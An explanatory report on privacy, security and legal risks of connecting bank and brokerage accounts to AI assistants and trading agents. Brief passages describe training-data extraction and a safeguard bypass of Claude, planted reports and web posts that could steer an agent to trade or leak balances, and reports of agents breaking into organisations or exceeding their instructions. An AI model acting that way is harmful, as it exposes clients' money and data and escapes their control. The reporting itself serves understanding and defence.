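Anyone who logs in as Ana can see what she sees. When OpenAI introduced account connections in ChatGPT, Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at the AI-security company Noma Security, said view-only access was much safer than letting an agent move money. But she warned in The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks* that someone who took over a ChatGPT account could see the owner's balances, spending, investments, debts and goals together. To get the same financial data elsewhere, a thief would have to get into Ana's bank and brokerage accounts separately, and still wouldn't find the goals she had discussed with ChatGPT. Kelley recommends adding a second login step and deleting chats and memories that are no longer useful.

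The connection that lets an app confirm that a client owns a bank account can also show a thief that a stolen password works. Smith (2026), in *Hackers Test Stolen Bank Logins Through Open Banking*, reported in October that criminals had used open-banking services, which connect bank accounts to apps, to check stolen logins for free. The criminals already had the passwords, so this was not a break-in at a data aggregator.

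### Breaking into firms and their suppliers

The largest recent breach at a US advice firm was at Osaic, and as far as is known it involved no impersonation. According to *Osaic reports another data breach aimed at clients* (Kelly, 2026), intruders had access to the firm's systems between 1 and 9 November 2026 and reached clients' Social Security numbers, account numbers and contact details. *Osaic Wealth data breach* (SafeinAI, 2026), which draws on state filings, puts the number of people affected at 3,336,120 and traces the theft to a flaw in internet-facing systems. Oversight by regulators did not prevent the breach, though Osaic's president, Shannon Reid, may still be right to distrust AI tools that no regulator oversees.

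Osaic's previous breach came through an outside vendor, whose systems intruders entered in 2021. The firm, then called Advisor Group, told clients and the state of Massachusetts in 2023.

Smaller breaches can expose more revealing facts. An intruder accessed clients' personal information at Edelman Financial Engines on 7 January 2026. The firm's letter to clients lists names, birthdates and contact details, Social Security numbers in some cases, and "other financial planning information". The Maine Attorney General records 5,083 people affected and gives the cause only as "other". *Mariner discloses cloud breach impacting nearly 9,000 individuals* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that a criminal downloaded files on nearly 9,000 people from cloud applications that only three employees at Mariner Wealth Advisors used. A client can replace an account number, but not planning information such as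 a medical history.

Some suppliers hold data that has little to do with advice. *IDscan's breach shines light on vendor risk in the age of AI* (Vigna, 2026) covers the theft of 153 million driver's licences from the identity-checking company IDscan. The theft shows how much data builds up when a few companies serve a whole industry. A broker's identity check may leave a copy of Ana's licence with a company she has never heard of. In October 2026, a breach at Amplitude, an analytics supplier to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, exposed Coinbase customers' contact data, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Customer Data Exposed in Vendor's Breach* (2026).

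An AI company's suppliers can also expose data. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company it used, that may have exposed the names, email addresses and user IDs of customers who build products on its models. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other vendors. The breach was in analytics software and did not involve tricking a model. If a client connects her accounts to ChatGPT, her exposure also depends on which of OpenAI's suppliers receive her data.

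## What AI providers keep and reuse

Ana can lose control of her data without any breach. When she connects her accounts to ChatGPT, OpenAI receives the data with her permission, but she still has an interest in how long the company keeps it, what else it uses it for and who else gets it. Encryption does little to protect her from the company, which has to read the data to answer her. She depends on its promises, and outsiders can rarely check whether a company keeps them.

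Retention is how long a company keeps data. Purpose limitation means not reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. If OpenAI kept Ana's clinic payments for ten years and used them only to answer her questions, it would respect purpose limitation, but a thief who broke in during the tenth year would still find them. If it used the payments to choose an advertisement and deleted them the next day, the short retention would not have prevented the misuse.

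Whoever receives a client's data last usually controls it. Finary, a wealth-tracking app that customers can connect to ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants, tells them that the assistant's provider receives their data as an independent controller. The provider decides how long to keep their conversations and whether to train models on them. Robinhood has a similar disclaimer about third-party AI providers.

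### What is left 31 days after Ana disconnects

Suppose Ana disconnects her bank and broker from ChatGPT on 1 March. In an earlier chat, ChatGPT told her she had paid the clinic $14,400 in 24 payments. She also mentioned that treatment might force her to stop work at 57, and ChatGPT saved that as a financial memory.

OpenAI promises to delete synced account data within 30 days of disconnection, in this case by 31 March. Her conversations and financial memories stay until she deletes them.

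| Data | Still held on day 31? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Balances, transactions, investments and debts copied from her accounts | No | Disconnecting was enough |
| The chat that mentions the $14,400 | Yes | Deleting the chat, then waiting up to 30 days |
| The memory that she may stop work at 57 | Yes | Deleting it on the Finances page |
| Chat text that OpenAI has already separated from her account | Possibly | Deleting the chat would not |
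| Plaid's own copy of her bank data | Possibly | A separate request to Plaid |

The 24 payment records are gone, but one sentence in a chat still contains the clinic's name and the total. If Ana notices this on 1 April and deletes the chat, OpenAI may take until 1 May to erase it, 61 days after she disconnected. If she had deleted the chat and the memory on 1 March, nearly everything would have been gone by the end of the month.

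OpenAI can keep chats beyond the 30-day limit if it has de-identified them or must keep them for security or legal reasons. In May 2025, a US judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those of consumers who had nothing to do with the dispute. The requirement applied to new chats until September.

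How long Plaid keeps its copy is less certain. ConductAtlas' *Plaid Terms of Use*, a third-party summary, warns that the company's terms could let it keep transaction history indefinitely on broad "legal, tax, or accounting" grounds, though Plaid may delete much more in practice. Customers can ask Plaid to delete their data, and California's privacy law gives it 45 days to respond.

People may also read what Ana wrote. OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors see users' content to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It advises users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review. That advice is hard to follow in a product that asks for two years of bank records, or as much history as the bank will supply.

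Ana could ask her most sensitive questions in a temporary chat, which doesn't appear in her history and can't reach her connected accounts. She would have to type in the figures herself, but rounded ones would do. A temporary chat can draw on existing memories, so she should also turn off personalisation. OpenAI may still keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days.

### How Anthropic's terms differ

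OpenAI may train its models on Ana's finance chats, as on any others, unless she has switched off the general setting that allows this. Anthropic says in *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) that it does not train on conversations in the Personal Finance hub, where users discuss their connected accounts. Anthropic's default is better because it protects people who never open their settings.

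The exclusion applies only within the hub. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts* that financial details in an ordinary Claude chat fall under the user's own privacy settings. If Ana pasted a bank statement into one of these chats with training switched on, Anthropic could keep a de-identified copy in its training systems for up to five years.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets other retention periods in its general rules for consumer accounts. Anthropic erases a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage rules, it may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. When a user rates an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps a record for five years.

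Claude appears to remember less than ChatGPT. According to Era's *How to use Claude Personal Finance with any bank*, once Claude has used someone's accounts in a chat, Anthropic designed it not to save anything from that chat to memory or search the chat later. Era sells a service that remembers such details, so it presents this as a shortcoming. Ana's plan to stop work at 57 would not come up months later in a conversation about something else, but she would have to explain it again each time she wanted advice.

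OpenAI is clearer than Anthropic about deletion. Anthropic's announcement says that Claude can no longer see an account's data after the user unlinks it, but gives no date for erasing stored copies. Anthropic's *Delete your Claude account* tells users to unlink their banks before a paid plan ends, because they cannot open Personal Finance afterwards. That date is easy to miss, and anyone who misses it has to follow a separate procedure. Users can also cut off access from Plaid's website.

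Either company can change its terms. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced the company's current training choice, with the five-year period. The longer period applied only to new or resumed chats, so someone who agreed to training and then returned to an old chat about their mortgage brought that chat under the new rule.

### What a model can memorise

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next word of its training text more accurately. Most text follows patterns that the model can learn, but an account number doesn't, so the model can predict it only by storing it, which researchers call memorisation.

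In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured memorisation by planting random strings in training text and checking how highly the trained model ranked each one among all the strings it could have been:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

A nine-digit account number has a billion possible values. A number the model had never seen would typically rank around the middle of the model's list, for an exposure of about 1. If Ana's number ranked 1,000th, its exposure would be about 20, and a thief working down the list would need 1,000 guesses. If it ranked first, with an exposure of about 30, the model might write it out when given the right opening words.

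Later studies recovered training text from language models. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) examined 1,800 outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that seemed likely to be memorised. They found that 604 were word-for-word copies of training text, some containing people's names, phone numbers and addresses. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, which eventually led it to produce unrelated text. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, and about 17% of the responses they tested contained memorised personal information.

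Commercial models still hold long passages of their training text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. They got only about 4% from GPT-4.1. Ana's bank data is very unlike a famous novel, which is copied and quoted all over the internet. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models produced a passage appearing ten times in the training text about 1,000 times as often as one appearing once.

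Ana's details might be less rare than they seem. If she asks for the same portfolio check every month, a year of chats could contain her salary, mortgage and clinic 12 times. Companies remove exact duplicates from training text, but answers that repeat the same facts in different words are harder to catch.

A rough calculation suggests how small the risk is for one person. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that a model with 6 billion weights had memorised at least 1% of its training text. Assume that a company trains on one in ten of Ana's chats, that identifying details survive its filters in one in 20 of those, and that the model memorises 1% of what survives. The chance for each chat is then:

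0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

Over 50 chats, the risk is about 1 in 400. The first two figures are guesses, and none of these studies tested a model trained on customers' finance chats. The 1% also comes from a test that gave the model the exact words preceding each passage, which a stranger would rarely know in Ana's case. The real risk to her is probably much lower, and well below the risk that someone logs into her account and reads the chats directly. But if a company had a million customers like her, a 1 in 400 risk would mean the model had memorised something from about 2,500 of them.

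Filtering makes a chat less likely to identify someone but doesn't rule it out. According to Anthropic's *Who can view my conversations?*, the company separates chats from the user's ID before anyone reviews them, and filters or obscures sensitive data. But a chat that mentions a clinic, an employer and a $210,000 mortgage may identify Ana even without her email address, just as a few purchases identified people in the coded card records.

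### Why deletion does not reach a trained model

Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Anthropic acknowledges this and says the data also stays in any training run already in progress. All training text changes the same weights, so no separate part of the model holds a particular client's chats. The only sure way to remove them is to retrain the model without them, which no company is likely to do for one customer, even one with a legal right to erasure.

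Unlearning trains a finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain text, which takes less computation than retraining it from scratch. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained 21% of what they were supposed to forget. That figure rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to reduce running costs, because the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

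Ana therefore gains most by switching off training before she discusses her finances. Switching it off later still helps, because Anthropic then also excludes her earlier chats from future training.

### When an adviser pastes in a client's file

Ana's adviser could send her data to the same companies without telling her. *ChatGPT does not know your client* (Fatchett, 2026) warns British firms that staff increasingly use AI to draft suitability reports, summarise meetings and prepare letters to clients, often with good intentions, to save time. If the adviser pastes notes about Ana's illness into a personal ChatGPT account, they stay in the adviser's chat history. She cannot see or delete them, and disconnecting her own accounts does not remove them. The adviser's setting, not hers, determines whether OpenAI may train on them.

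Advisers disagree about whether a paid subscription protects client data well enough. Reggie Fairchild, who runs an advice firm in South Carolina, says in Financial Planning's *Free AI tools fall short for advisors handling client data* that his firm uses paid ChatGPT nearly every day and that stronger privacy controls were the most important benefit of upgrading. George Chang, an adviser in San Francisco, thinks no paid consumer version is good enough for sensitive client data, and that firms need enterprise subscriptions whose agreements they have read carefully.

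The companies' terms support Chang. OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts, depending on the user's settings, but by default it doesn't train on content from its business plans or its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. The choice Anthropic gave users in 2025 about training on their data covers its Free, Pro and Max plans, but not Claude for Work or the API, including API access through Amazon or Google. An adviser who pays $200 a month for a personal plan is therefore still under a consumer contract.

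Opting out of training does not make a personal account suitable. Marta Hovanesian, a privacy lawyer, told Financial Planning that free versions lack adequate safeguards even when users opt out, because retention, security and access controls also matter. An adviser who leaves the firm keeps any client notes stored in a personal account. With a business account, the firm can close the login and control what happens to the chats. The 2025 court order covered OpenAI's Plus and Pro users but not its Enterprise customers.

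Even under a business contract, the AI company keeps a copy of Ana's data, and a firm can choose to share its content for training. Chang noted that larger firms can run AI within their own closed systems, which smaller firms usually can't afford. He uses public tools for general knowledge and keeps sensitive client information out of the free ones. An adviser can ask how early withdrawals from a retirement account work without revealing anything about Ana.

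A client may have less protection when she uses AI herself than when her adviser uses it. Her adviser's employer can negotiate a business contract, but ChatGPT's Finances feature came to the consumer plans Plus and Pro.

### Advertising in the same product

ChatGPT carries advertising, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* argues that combining ads with intimate financial data in one product will draw scrutiny from regulators and users. Within ten weeks of launching the ads, OpenAI began charging advertisers per click instead of per thousand views. It therefore earns more when ads match what users want, and bank statements are among the best sources of that information.

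OpenAI replies that it does not sell users' data, share their conversations with advertisers or build audience segments from those conversations. An audience segment is a group of people, such as likely early retirees, that an advertiser can pay to reach.

These commitments would prevent the worst outcome, in which an insurer buys a list of people who pay cancer clinics, but they don't stop OpenAI from using a conversation to choose an ad on its own systems. When OpenAI announced advertising in January 2026, it said it would match ads to the topic of the conversation. An advertiser can learn something from that without receiving any chats. For example, a company selling annuities, which pay a regular income, might run an ad that appears when people discuss retiring early. If Ana clicks on it and fills in a form, the company can infer what she was discussing.

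OpenAI also said in January that Plus and Pro subscribers would not see ads. Those are the plans that have Finances, so The Next Web's objection applies less to the feature as launched than to its possible expansion. OpenAI says it wants to make Finances available to everyone, including people on plans with ads. If it does, it will have to say whether account data and financial memories can influence which ads those users see.

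The data also has commercial uses besides advertising. OpenAI plans to work with Intuit, which makes tax and personal-finance software, to let users get a credit card recommendation in ChatGPT, check their odds of approval and apply. Ana might find that useful, but if either company earned a fee for each application, a recommendation could serve that company's interests as well as hers.

Anthropic shows no ads or sponsored recommendations in Claude and sells no credit cards, loans or savings accounts. Ehsan contrasts this with budgeting apps, many of which earn referral fees when users sign up for financial products. Anthropic has less reason to reuse Ana's spending data to sell her products, but it still benefits commercially if she connects her accounts, because daily use helps keep people subscribed.

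OpenAI already promotes such connections to its users. Osaic's Shannon Reid told Cohen that ChatGPT often sends her messages suggesting she connect her bank account so it can find subscriptions she is overpaying for.

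## Permission to see accounts and permission to trade

A client who connects her accounts to ChatGPT grants read access (permission to see account data) but not trading authority (permission to place orders). Restricting one does not restrict the other.

Limiting what an agent can see does not limit its trades. An agent that knew nothing about a client's mortgage could still put the client's whole account into one company. It could also work out the client's holdings by placing orders, because brokers usually reject an order to sell more shares than the client owns. The agent could offer shares at a price too high for anyone to pay, then cancel the order if the broker accepted it. By choosing each order size to halve the range of possible holdings, it could find the exact size of any holding up to about 1,000 shares in ten attempts.

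### Robinhood's separate account

On 27 May, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents. The customer links an agent, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, through Robinhood's MCP connection and puts money into a new account for it to trade with. At launch, agents could trade only shares, and Robinhood planned to add options and cryptocurrency. The company told customers that the agent would have access only to the funds they deposited in that account.

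A connected agent can see much more than the money it has access to. Robinhood's help page *Agentic Trading overview* says the agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including the account numbers. It can also read every position and balance, all transactions and past orders, and the customer's watchlists and saved market scans.

Suppose Ana keeps $180,000 at Robinhood and moves $5,000 of it into the agent's account. If the agent buys shares outright, it can lose at most $5,000, less than 3% of her money, but it can still read about the other $175,000. Depositing only $500 would reduce her maximum loss to $500 without improving her privacy.

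The client's order history would show any sudden sale, which can hint at illness or a lost job. A watchlist shows investments she has considered but never bought, so Islamic funds on it could reveal her religion. A caller who knew her account numbers could more easily pose as Robinhood staff.

Robinhood has a good reason for letting the agent see accounts other than its own. It suggests that customers ask their agents to check a portfolio for concentrated holdings, and an agent that saw only the $5,000 in its own account could not tell that half of Ana's other stocks were shares in her employer. Past orders can also supply the purchase prices needed for tax advice. But neither task requires her account numbers or watchlists, and Robinhood could let customers choose which accounts the agent can see.

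Robinhood already limits what its credit-card agent, launched the same day, can see. The agent gets a virtual card with a spending limit that the customer sets, and by default it cannot see the main card number or any other Robinhood account information. This shows that Robinhood can restrict an agent's view as well as its spending, although a shopping agent needs less information than an investment agent.

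Robinhood has since changed its controls on trading. In May it said only that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". On a later product page, it says that customers review each trade before the agent places it, with approvals on by default. Customers can also set up agents inside its app and connect them to outside data services, and in future will be able to leave them to research and trade continuously. The page doesn't repeat the list of what agents can read, but nothing on it suggests the list is shorter. Robinhood says there that opening an agent account authorises outside AI agents "to view your account data", without limiting this to the account they trade in.

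### What trade approvals prevent

Approvals give Ana a chance to stop an order she didn't want, whether the agent misunderstood her or a planted article misled it. They protect her only if she reads them. An agent that adjusted eight funds every week could ask for 416 approvals a year, and many people would stop reading them. According to the help page, an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to.

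Even a careful customer may see an order without the reason for it. If Ana's agent acted on a false report like the ones Wang and Saxena invented, she might see only an ordinary-looking request to sell 40 shares of a company she knows.

Trade approvals don't limit what an agent reads. By the time Ana sees a proposed trade, the agent has already loaded her portfolio, and the AI company's computers have processed it. An agent that proposes no trades never triggers an approval, however much data it reads. Robinhood promises a notification for every trade but mentions none for reading data.

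Robinhood's suggested uses include searching news and social-media sentiment, so an outsider could steal data through an agent that has web search. If a post tricked the agent into putting Ana's balances into a search query, there would be no order for her to reject. The small separate account would not help, because its size doesn't limit what the agent could send.

Ana can disconnect the agent with a tap, which stops it from making more trades or reading more of her account data. The AI company's terms still govern the data it has already received.

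### Three ways into an account

An agent can access a client's account using the client's password, a limited access token, or a connection the broker has built for agents.

If Ana gives the agent her password, it can log in as she would. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) describes an older version of this called screen scraping, in which a company uses a customer's login to copy data from a bank's website. The agent can also open Ana's tax forms and messages, and it may be able to change her address or send money unless the broker requires a further check. Because the password is correct whoever enters it, the broker may not be able to tell whether Ana, her agent or a thief has logged in.

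A limited access token is a code that a bank or broker issues to one app after the client has logged in on the firm's own site. If Ana lets the app see her balances and transactions but not make transfers, the firm's computers will refuse a transfer request made with that token. Many connections through data aggregators such as Plaid work this way.

A broker's MCP connection usually relies on a token too, but the broker also builds the tools the agent can call. If none of those tools can withdraw money, the agent can't make a withdrawal through the connection, even if something it reads persuades it to try. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*, reports that the assistants could analyse portfolios, set up savings plans and, with the user's approval, place trades, but could not make payments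 or withdraw money.

| | Shared password | Limited access token | Broker's MCP connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can see | Everything the client sees after logging in | The accounts and types of data covered by the token | Whatever the broker offers; at Robinhood, all the client's accounts |
| What the agent can do | Almost anything the client can | Usually only read | Only what the broker's tools allow |
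| How the client withdraws access | Change the password, which cuts off every app that uses it | Cancel the permission for that app | Disconnect that agent |
| What the broker can log | Activity that may look like the client's own | Which app or aggregator asked, for what and when | Each request and order the agent sends |

The broker's connection gives it the best records. Robinhood says its support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did, which should help settle disputes. Like other logs, these records could contain private facts, such as Ana's reason for selling. No broker can log what happens to her data after it reaches the AI company.

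Logs of token requests may not show whether the customer prompted them. The Congressional Research Service reports a complaint from JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, that many data requests do not follow from anything the customer has just done. The apps send them under a permission the customer granted once, when opening an account. The bank can see that an app requested Ana's transactions at 3 a.m., but not whether she did anything to prompt the request.

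### Why banks and brokers blocked agents in October 2026

Meta's Muse agent, launched in September 2026, could read users' balances, transactions, investments and mortgage details through Plaid. Shares in Schwab and LPL Financial fell more than 6% in one day on fears that it would compete with them (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" into its systems.

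A JPMorgan spokesperson told Hong that the bank blocks agents that try to log in with customers' details but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open-banking providers. JPMorgan therefore objected to agents logging in as customers or acting on their accounts, but nothing it told Hong suggests it would stop Muse from reading an account through Plaid. The block does more to prevent unauthorised transfers than to keep Ana's data away from AI companies.

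Other banks have taken similar positions, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a Chinese news report. Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or trade directly on its digital platforms. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to take part in authorising any transfer out of an account.

Charles Schwab, which holds $13.3 trillion of clients' assets, also blocks agents that log in as clients. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told advisers on 28 October that the firm might see a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week. He took this small number to mean that few clients want to hand over their logins, though Schwab can count only the agents it detects.

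EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reports that Schwab is also running a limited trial in which traders can connect one AI model to its MCP system. Schwab checks the client's identity itself and does not let the model move money out of an account. It plans to add more clients and models in the coming months. Human advisers who keep their clients' assets at Schwab can give Claude read-only access to Schwab's systems.

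Wurster told investors that some clients already trade through language models and that the number is growing. Permission to move money out of an account is separate from permission to see it or trade in it, and withholding it prevents the simplest kind of theft. A thief who can only trade in victims' accounts can still profit by buying shares in a tiny company, making the hijacked accounts buy them at a higher price, and selling into that demand. The victims are left with shares worth much less than they paid.

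#### The banks' case

The banks' security argument is strongest against shared passwords. Criminals also log in as customers, and they are harder to spot if a bank lets unknown software do the same. Some of the incidents in the news are weaker support because no customer had authorised the agents involved. Hong mentions AI agents that gained unauthorised access to a public Medicare statistics service, and a crime campaign in which three AI agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records. An Axios report, covered in EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), is more relevant. It said that some agents reached bank customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify this.

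No US federal law fully determines how an agent's developer, the company that deploys it and the user should share a loss, according to 财联社. Dimon says customers who authorise an agent must take responsibility for that decision, and Robinhood's terms also put the risk on the customer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI developers should be responsible for their products and not be exempt from liability.

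Regulation E limits what US consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. But a transfer generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access and had not told the bank to stop honouring that person's transfers. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as such a person. The regulation also excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker, so it would give Ana little protection if an agent lost her money on bad trades. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test consumer-protection law and lead to litigation.

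#### The case for customers and competitors

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that agents could move customers' idle cash to wherever it earns the most. The average US checking account pays about 0.1% a year, and some online accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. If Ana kept $20,000 in checking, an agent that moved it could raise her yearly interest from $20 to between $660 and $1,000. Her bank would lose a cheap source of money to lend. Charlie Scharf, who runs Wells Fargo, called the worry completely overblown, since customers have long been able to switch to better rates online. But most of them haven't switched, and an agent could do it for them.

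The firms also want customers to use products they control. Schwab introduced its own assistant, Charley, in late September, and it offers independent advice firms a $4,800 credit towards business subscriptions to Claude. A client who prefers a rival's assistant has to wait until Schwab gives it access.

Fees could restrict customers' choice less visibly than blocking access. In 2025, JPMorgan told aggregators that it would charge for customer data, and that September it agreed a price with Plaid. More than 80 chief executives of financial-technology companies had urged President Trump to stop such fees, arguing in a letter reported by Vixio that large banks were protecting their market position. Banks reply that they have to recover the cost of building and securing the connections, which is a fair point. But a bank that blocks password-based access and also sets the price of the safer connection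 has considerable power over which assistants its customers can afford to use.

If agents could reliably identify themselves, banks could refuse shared passwords and still let customers choose their agents. Meta and Sierra, a customer-service AI company, are developing a standard called Poppy, which covers how a personal agent identifies itself and gets the customer's permission. The standard would help a bank tell Ana's agent from a thief's, but it would not by itself limit how much of her data the agent reads.

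### What section 1033 would guarantee

The US has an open-banking law, but the rule that puts it into practice is on hold. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial companies to give consumers data about their own accounts on request, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In October 2024 the CFPB finished a rule that also required banks with at least $850 million in assets to pass the data, including 24 months of transactions, to apps that a customer authorised, without charging for it.

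The rule also restricts the apps. A company may collect, use and keep only what is "reasonably necessary" for the product the consumer asked for, which is close to data minimisation. Under the rule, targeted advertising, cross-selling and selling the data do not count as part of another product. If Ana asked for a check on her investment risk, an app would struggle to justify collecting the names of the shops she uses. But a company that offered to manage all her finances could justify collecting almost everything, so the limit depends heavily on how broadly a company describes its product.

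Permission lasts for at most one year. If Ana had authorised an app on 15 May 2026, it would have to ask her again by 15 May 2027 or stop collecting her data. She could also withdraw permission earlier, and the rule requires the app to make that as easy as giving it. Whether permission expires or she withdraws it, the company must also stop using and keeping the data it already has, except where it still reasonably needs the data for the product she requested. Disconnecting an agent, by contrast, only stops it from collecting more.

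#### Who may ask on a customer's behalf

The Dodd-Frank Act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. When Congress wrote this in 2010, it meant a person or company with authority to act for someone else, not software. In its rule, the CFPB interpreted the words broadly enough to include apps that a customer has authorised. Banks sued on the day the CFPB finished the rule, arguing that the agency had exceeded its legal powers and that the law gives a right to consumers, not to commercial middlemen.

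In August 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB reopened the question of who can act as a customer's representative, along with fees, data security and liability, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*. A narrow definition might include only someone with a legal duty to put the customer's interests first. Ana's human adviser might then be able to demand her data from the bank, while the company behind her AI assistant could get it only on terms the bank sets.

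A narrow reading could also weaken Ana's privacy, because the rule's limits apply only to companies that collect data as authorised third parties. If AI companies lost that status, they would lose their right to the data, but they would also no longer have to collect only what they need, ask for her permission again each year or stop collecting when she tells them to. She could still download her transactions and upload the file to a chatbot, and the rule would not restrict what the company did with it.

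#### Where the rule stands

A federal court in Kentucky suspended the rule's deadlines on 29 October 2025 and barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the bureau finishes reconsidering it. The largest banks would otherwise have had to comply by April 2026. The rule remains in the federal code, and an appeals court has paused the appeals, according to Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from a company that sells data-sharing services to banks.

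The CFPB sent its proposed replacement for the rule to the White House for review in August 2026, as Consumer Finance Monitor reported in *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). In October, the proposal was still under review and unpublished. The usual 90-day review period ended in early November, though reviews can take longer. Once the review ends, the public can comment before the CFPB adopts anything, so a final replacement is probably still months away.

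The most likely known change concerns fees. In June, lawyers at Ballard Spahr reported that the CFPB was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). A fee would discourage needless collection, since an assistant that refreshes Ana's account every day makes at least 365 requests a year, while one that refreshes it weekly makes about 52. But it would also give the company a reason to download as much as it could each time and keep it.

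New York may act first. Two matching bills introduced in March 2026 would ban fees for passing data to authorised apps, extend access rights to small businesses and allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Both were still in committee in October.

#### How far it reaches brokerage accounts

Even if the 2024 rule were in effect, it would probably leave out most of Ana's portfolio. It covers card issuers, institutions that hold consumers' accounts and some payment companies, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *CFPB reopens its open banking rule for comment*. It takes its definition of an account from Regulation E, which centres on checking, savings and similar accounts that people use to make payments. A cash account at a broker with a debit card could qualify, but an ordinary account holding shares and funds is much less likely to.

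Another obstacle is that the Dodd-Frank Act bars the CFPB from enforcing the act against brokers and investment advisers regulated by the Securities and Exchange Commission when they act in that role. Many brokers share portfolio data voluntarily through Plaid, but a client has little recourse under section 1033 if a broker refuses. Schwab can therefore decide which AI models may connect, and Robinhood can decide how much an agent may read, largely without regard to the rule.

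Ana's right to share her records would be clearest for her checking account, which shows her payments to the clinic. It would be much weaker for her brokerage account, which shows whether she is taking too much risk and matters far more to her question.

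## Giving the agent less data

Software on the firm's or the client's own computers can reduce what an agent reads by filtering the client's records before they reach the model, which a small trading account or a trade approval cannot do. The software can delete a fact (redaction) or replace it with a code and keep the key elsewhere (pseudonymisation). It can also make a fact less precise, by sending a range instead of a balance, or summarise many records as one total. The company that operates the model then never receives the original data.

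### Rewriting Ana's request

Suppose a service normally sends Ana's whole file to a model along with her question about risk. The file holds her name, address, date of birth, salary and mortgage, her retirement, taxable and checking account numbers, and two years of transactions. It also shows that $150,000 of her $180,000 is in stocks.

The software removes the identifiers first. The file is linked to Ana, so the software can search for her name and delete it everywhere, and it can find email addresses and phone numbers with simple patterns. None of these facts affects her risk, so removing them doesn't make the advice worse. Someone who later reads the AI company's logs can't look her up by name.

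The model needs to tell the taxable account from the retirement one, so the software replaces each account number with a code such as RETIREMENT_1 rather than deleting it. The software uses the same code throughout and puts the real number back when the answer returns. *Prεεmpt* (2025) instead uses format-preserving encryption, which turns a 16-digit card number into a different 16-digit number. Older systems that require 16 digits will accept the new number, but a person could mistake it for a real card number.

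Next, the software reduces two years of transactions to one figure, say $5,200 a month, which removes the names of the clinic, the shops and the friends who send Ana money. The advice depends on how long the clinic costs may last and whether she may stop work early. The figure doesn't show either, so the software has to ask her. She expects the clinic to cost $28,800 over four years and still plans to retire at 65.

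Then it turns ages and balances into ranges. Last, it does the arithmetic itself, using the exact figures. Ana's questionnaire gives γ = 3, so the formula puts 65% in stocks. With $28,800 set aside, that comes to about $98,000, so she should sell about $52,000.

| Fact | In the firm's records | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, date of birth | All three | Nothing |
| Accounts | Three account numbers | RETIREMENT_1, TAXABLE_1, CHECKING_1 |
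| Age and retirement | 52, retiring at 65 | 50–54, retiring in 10–14 years |
| Salary | $95,000 | $75,000–$100,000 |
| Investments | $180,000 | $150,000–$200,000 |
| Mortgage | $210,000 | $200,000–$250,000 |
| Spending | Every payment, including 24 to the clinic | $5,000–$5,500 a month |
| Cash she will need | $28,800 over four years | $25,000–$30,000 within five years |
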